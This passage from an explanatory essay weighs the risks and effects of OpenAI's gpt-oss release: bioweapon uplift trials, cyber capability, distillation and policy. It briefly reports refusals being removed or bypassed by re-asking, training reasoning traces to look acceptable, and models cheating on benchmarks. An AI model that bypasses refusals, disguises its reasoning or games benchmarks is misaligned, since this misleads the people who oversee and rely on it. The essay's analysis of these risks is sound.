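David Manheim called the release about as responsible as possible, but added that this was "a very low bar". He thought gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful to an attacker than models already available without monitoring, which in his view could "already enable bioterrorism". He therefore thought the marginal risk was low because the absolute risk was already high, which is not very reassuring.

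Others thought the absolute risk was low too. Isopropylpod, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quoted, said that OpenAI had tuned the model to do well on standard tests, but that it often did worse than the largest Qwen models on less familiar ones and made up facts at an "absurd rate". The commenter concluded that it posed "next to zero risk because it just isn't very capable". Greenblatt found this plausible, since he had looked only at the test results. He pointed out that rival open models were probably tuned to the tests as well, so accounting for this might change the estimate of how capable they all were more than the comparison between them.

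Another commenter, who had worked in a biology laboratory, doubted that any written test could settle the matter. Making a biological weapon takes manual skills that are hard to describe, such as handling a pipette without contaminating the sample.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps with such work. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, were given eight weeks to work through five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

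Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, though a difference that size could be due to chance. The team combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a moderate disadvantage to a 2.6-fold improvement.

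The participants had access to o3 and o4-mini, the closed models gpt-oss most resembles, but did not use gpt-oss itself. The comparison group had no language models, which is close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's definition of High. The trial is therefore more informative about absolute risk than OpenAI's comparisons with Kimi K2 and Qwen3. It somewhat supports the view that models of this strength were not yet turning novices into capable virologists.

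That support is limited. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Nobody had fine-tuned the models for biology, and Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They cited OpenAI's study of gpt-oss as an example of research on the worst case. The trial also doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

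By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that on computer-based work, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better still. Together, the two studies suggest that, in 2025, laboratory work held novices back more than a lack of information did. Fine-tuning gpt-oss could remove its refusals and let it supply more information, but it would not give anyone practical laboratory skills.

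### Attackers and newer open models

Cyberattackers have no laboratory work to slow them down. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking ability of the leading closed models and giving criminals alternatives to monitored services. Underground markets were also selling jailbroken and custom models.

Some of these options are very cheap. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested newer Chinese open models and found them only four to five months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. A long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers could get past the refusal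 by asking again.

This is good evidence that the danger from open models rose quickly after August 2025, as Mowshowitz feared, but poor evidence about gpt-oss, which could not complete OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. An attacker in 2026 could download a much better model for free. The figures also do not show that a series of small, carefully tested steps caused the rise, since several of the developers involved did little such testing.

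Direct evidence about the misuse of gpt-oss is scarce. Petropoulos and colleagues counted hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, and notes that it is hard to trace what anyone does with an open model.

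*Beyond the Binary* (2026) cautions against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence that open models are safe. For gpt-oss, that absence is very weak evidence, because even if the odds of a pandemic were 1 in 15,000, Greenblatt would expect the same uneventful year as someone who thought the model harmless.

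## Did the release help Chinese developers, as he predicted?

Chinese researchers trained models on the output of gpt-oss, but the documented examples are small models, and the American chipmaker Nvidia used gpt-oss in the same way. When a Chinese model came unusually close to the best American models in July 2026, observers suspected its developer of copying Claude, a closed model from the American company Anthropic.

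### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). For a reasoning model, the developer collects hard questions, has the teacher answer them, throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Each example includes the teacher's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer, so the student learns to imitate the reasoning as well as the answer.

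Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, set out the mathematics. Ideally, the student would give every possible response y to a question x the same probability as the teacher does. The mismatch between them is

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(y | x) · [log p_T(y | x) − log p_S(y | x)]

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities and the sum runs over all possible responses. There are far too many responses to add up, so developers sample some from the teacher and train the student to make each of them more probable. Larger and more varied samples represent the teacher better, which is one reason a fast, cheap teacher is useful.

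Closed reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 generally don't show users their raw traces, as *Learning to Reason* (2025) points out. Anyone running gpt-oss can read all its traces and produce as many as their hardware allows. They can also see the probability the model gave each token and have it continue another model's half-finished work.

Mowshowitz also feared that outsiders would work out OpenAI's training methods. Any clues would come more from the models' behaviour than from their design, which is standard. According to VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models*, for example, the developer Kyle Corbitt concluded from the models' uneven abilities that OpenAI had trained them mainly on synthetic data, meaning text written by other AI models. OpenAI had said only that the training text focused on science, coding and general knowledge. Corbitt's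 guess may be right, but it is far too general to let anyone reproduce the training.

### The forecast

Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's model card did not mention distillation. He thought the cost of very good synthetic data had "just plummeted", and he said the following would be highly unsurprising:

1. OpenAI releases gpt-oss.
2. Chinese companies rush to distil it, build on it and combine it with their own models. They also work out much of what OpenAI did, and an explosion of new models follows within months.
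3. The gap between Chinese and American models narrows.
4. People cite the new models as evidence that China is catching up and that export controls, the American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, have failed.

The last step would be particularly perverse, because an American company's gift would have become an argument against an American policy.

Mowshowitz called the help to China "the main practical cost of this release". He regarded direct misuse as a real and severe danger but an unlikely one, whereas he expected distillation to happen.

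He thought the best counterargument was that nobody would want to use the models if they weren't good enough. But he feared that gpt-oss might be strong enough in a few subjects to be worth copying and too weak elsewhere for people to build products on. The release would then hurt America without bringing the benefit its supporters had promised.

Mowshowitz also worried that developers working from gpt-oss might train it to make its reasoning traces look acceptable, which OpenAI had chosen not to do. He calls such training "The Most Forbidden Technique", and asked what would happen if those developers' test scores then improved in the short term. Distillation differs because the student model learns by copying the teacher's traces and is not rewarded for reasoning that looks good.

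### The case for an American open model

Supporters of American open models were mostly thinking about users. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the open model OLMo, argued for such models when Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma were the main Western alternatives to DeepSeek and Qwen. In a piece that Willison quoted, he argued that Llama and Gemma had restrictive licences that a company's IT department might well reject, which left Western developers a big opportunity. Companies also had reasons to hesitate over the Chinese models, because without the training data nobody could rule out that a model would write code with hidden weaknesses or bring Chinese political values into Western business systems.

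gpt-oss solved the licence problem but not the data problem, because OpenAI kept its training data private as well. A company that prefers gpt-oss to Qwen on security grounds is trusting OpenAI more than Alibaba, which may be sensible but is not something it can check.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House and later joined OpenAI, argued more broadly in 2024 that open protocols and open software tend to set global standards, so America would almost certainly need to lead in open AI to set them again. Mowshowitz quoted the passage in *On Kimi K3*, his July 2026 review of a Chinese model. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, likewise argued that the leading American labs would be fine but that the country needed to enable open alternatives.

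These arguments are compatible with Mowshowitz's forecast, because a good American open model could win users from Qwen and Alibaba could still learn from it. The disagreement is over which effect would be larger, and both effects depend on how good gpt-oss was.

### How good was gpt-oss?

Mowshowitz called gpt-oss's science and mathematics scores excellent, and some early users were enthusiastic. The programmer Taelin found the larger model clearly smarter than Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen3 in initial tests, and Willison called the smaller one "a really good model".

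Many others thought the model had learned only a narrow set of skills. Corbitt described it as great at the tasks OpenAI had trained it on and really bad at everything else, including creative writing. Several users saw it insert equations into poems.

The most common complaint was about the models' poor general knowledge. A commenter called phil111 cited a score of 6.7 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and said similar-sized models from Google and Mistral scored 10 to 12 per cent. The 6.7 per cent score was for gpt-oss-20b, and the larger model did considerably better.

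Some of the bad reviews were probably due to bad hosting. Håvard Ihle ran both models on WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems, first through a service that chose the host automatically and then through a single host, Fireworks. The larger model's score rose from 35.5 to 40.2 per cent, and the smaller one's rose from 30.0 to 35.9, about what the larger model had scored on the first run. But hosting can't explain the models' lack of knowledge, because the SimpleQA scores are OpenAI's own.

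The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked gpt-oss-120b behind two larger Chinese models, R1 and Qwen3 235B, which scored 59 and 64 on its combined index (Willison, 2025). Chinese developers therefore already had stronger open models of their own to use as teachers. gpt-oss offered them speed, low cost and a different style of reasoning.

### A reader's objection

The reader who had called gpt-oss "ignorant about its own ignorance" used this point against the forecast. Alibaba had already released a Qwen model that matched gpt-oss-120b on the tests where gpt-oss did well, without its weaknesses elsewhere. The Qwen model was bigger and slower to run, but the reader did not think this mattered much, because Alibaba had mature systems for distillation and reinforcement learning, and producing data faster doesn't help if the data isn't useful. The reader thought the same was true of DeepSeek.

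The reader also expected gpt-oss to be hard to fine-tune, because small changes to its input format could make it produce gibberish.

A third complaint was about two analyses, written by Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3-pro, that Mowshowitz had cited to support the forecast. o3-pro had written that gpt-oss would probably help China match GPT-4-class models six to nine months sooner. The reader replied that Chinese developers had already matched them in 2024. o3-pro had also suggested that small distilled models would let China get round its chip shortage, although DeepSeek and Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, were already serving far larger models at scale. Claude had called the size of R1 a rumour, even though anyone could download the model and check.

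Mowshowitz answered that he had noticed most of the glaring errors. He had taken the analyses to mean that gpt-oss would matter if it improved on existing models and not otherwise. This is more cautious than his review, where he quoted o3-pro's predictions at length and immediately followed them with the remark about the main practical drawback. His reply also does not address the reader's main point, because Alibaba's alternative was its own model.

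### Models trained on gpt-oss

Alibaba did use gpt-oss to train a model. In January 2026, Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud released DASD-4B-Thinking, which has 4 billion parameters. They started from a small Qwen model and trained it on 448,000 examples, with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher.

The resulting model beat Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. It scored 83.3 per cent against 81.3 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, 68.4 against 65.8 on the science test GPQA Diamond, and 67.5 against 55.2 on a set of programming problems from LiveCodeBench. This is the clearest documented case of the second step in Mowshowitz's forecast.

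It is weaker evidence that Alibaba needed gpt-oss. Yan and colleagues chose another company's model as the teacher partly to show that their method worked across unrelated models, and the method was also new. They trained the student first on the teacher's most predictable answers, then on more varied ones, and favoured passages to which the teacher assigned a high probability and the student a low one. Finally, they had gpt-oss rewrite the later parts of the student's overlong answers. In a smaller experiment, they replaced gpt-oss with one of Alibaba's own larger models. After training on 25,000 of its mathematics examples, the student scored 71.3 per cent on the AIME. With 50,000 examples from gpt-oss, it scored 71.9 or 76.1 per cent, depending on how varied the samples were. Alibaba's own model therefore looks like a workable substitute, though perhaps a slightly worse one.

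The team also had to clean up gpt-oss's output, which tended to be repetitive and sometimes included tool calls in the middle of an answer. Student models trained on the repetitive text could repeat themselves endlessly.

In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory report that Qwen3-8B, which could already reason, got worse after they trained it on programming solutions written entirely by gpt-oss-120b. They attribute this to a difference in style. Qwen tends to open with phrases like "Okay, let's see" and gpt-oss does not, so in their account the training went into changing how Qwen writes.

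To fix this, they had the two models write each reasoning trace together. gpt-oss wrote the parts that solve the problem, Qwen wrote the connecting phrases, and small classifiers controlled when to switch between them. The table shows the percentage of problems the student solved.

| Programming test | Qwen3-8B before | After training on gpt-oss text | After training on jointly written text |
|---|---|---|---|
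| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.09 | 41.32 | 62.87 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 49.58 | 36.57 | 55.43 |
| LiveCodeBench-Pro | 25.35 | 22.10 | 36.69 |
| OJBench | 18.75 | 8.73 | 25.43 |

The reader was therefore partly right that gpt-oss's outputs would be awkward to use, but two Chinese teams worked around the problem within nine months. The joint method also worked with DeepSeek R1 and a large Qwen model as teachers, so gpt-oss was again useful but replaceable.

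One advantage of gpt-oss may have been its shorter reasoning. *Learning to Reason* compares models trained on traces from gpt-oss with those trained on traces from DeepSeek R1. The two groups reached similar accuracy on mathematics, but the gpt-oss group wrote about a quarter as many tokens. Shorter reasoning takes less computing power, which would help Chinese companies that are short of chips.

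American developers also benefited. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia used gpt-oss-120b to write solutions to competition mathematics, reasoning traces for science questions and some of the general conversation in its training data. Nvidia also used it to help translate 580,000 theorems from ordinary language, which produced about 550,000 statements for the proof checker Lean. For programming and computer tasks, Nvidia used DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. It filtered out some traces because some of the teacher models, which it did not name, produced text promoting nationalistic narratives, with phrases such as "our party".

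Borrowing clearly went both ways across the Pacific. A release that helps everyone narrows the gap only if it helps the followers more.

None of these projects shows that a Chinese company trained its flagship model on gpt-oss. A company could have done so without disclosing it, since developers usually keep the data behind their reasoning models private, as Huang and colleagues note. Three million downloads a month in early 2026 suggest that gpt-oss found more practical use than Mowshowitz expected, but they don't show who was using it or why.

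### Kimi K3 and the narrowing gap

In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. Mowshowitz expected it to become the strongest open model. He put it at least four months behind the best closed models, and his median guess was six. By his account, DeepSeek was roughly eight months behind when it released R1 in January 2025, and the gap had gone up and down since then. He thought the gap was now the smallest yet, though he added that more was happening each month than before.

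Other estimates supported the same conclusion. Mowshowitz read the British AI Security Institute's figures as showing that open models were six to ten months behind on hacking tasks in 2025 and four to seven months behind just before Kimi K3. An unofficial calculation using a combined index from the research group Epoch AI put Kimi K3 six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. A large one-off boost from gpt-oss would probably have put Chinese developers ahead of that trend a year later, but a small or gradual effect would be hard to see.

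In explaining Kimi K3, Mowshowitz credited its size, Moonshot's own innovations and distillation from Claude, but not gpt-oss. He thought distillation was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story". One user found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. The researcher Gavin Leech guessed that distillation accounted for 15 per cent of the model's unusually large gains on benchmarks. He thought much more came from tuning the model to benchmarks and from cheating on them.

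In September 2026 a US government advisory accused Chinese companies of distilling closed American models, a charge that hardly applies to gpt-oss because its licence lets anyone use it for training. If the accusation is true, it weakens Mowshowitz's prediction that the release would help Chinese developers. A company that could collect answers from Claude had a much better source of training data than gpt-oss, and OpenAI could not have prevented that by keeping gpt-oss private.

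The fourth step of the forecast came true almost word for word. After Kimi K3, Axios ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead", which relied on a single ranking. Mowshowitz complained that such reasoning had repeatedly persuaded people in Washington, and that each time some of them concluded America should sell China more chips. But he traced the pattern back to R1, which came out seven months before gpt-oss. Some Chinese developers had also moved quickly without much help from OpenAI's release. In November 2025 Lambert wrote, in a passage Willison (2025) quoted, that many had needed only six months to roughly match the best open models.

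### Where Mowshowitz stood in 2026

Kimi K3 alarmed parts of the Trump administration, which considered banning Chinese open models. Mowshowitz firmly opposed a ban, though he thought the government should consider keeping such models out of critical infrastructure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a long list of companies responded with an open letter supporting open weights. OpenAI signed it, and Google and SpaceX signed later.

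In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz dismissed the letter as "completely meaningless and content-free". He argued that the companies gave up nothing by signing, and that many of them stood to gain if AI models became a cheap commodity because they sell products used alongside the models. He pointed out that Nvidia and Microsoft were not offering to open up their own software. He preferred the position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposed a ban on open models but wanted chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

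Mowshowitz's general view had hardly changed. He headed one section "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", arguing that anyone can strip out a model's protections. But he conceded that the level of capability at which open models become too dangerous "has proven higher than I expected". He saw about a 10 per cent chance that people would regret the release of Kimi K3, and about a 2 per cent chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake. His main fear was an open model as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills. He expected one by the end of 2026 unless the Chinese government intervened.

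He also still believed that open releases help others catch up, and said this had been important historically, but he did not cite gpt-oss as an example. His Kimi K3 review lists ten earlier occasions since R1 that had, or could have, set off a panic about China. The list includes GPT-5, because its launch disappointed people, but not gpt-oss, which was released two days earlier. He did not mention gpt-oss when he discussed the letter either.

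The American open stack Altman had hoped for was still some way off. That summer the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was reportedly meeting AI companies to discuss how American open models could catch up with China's.
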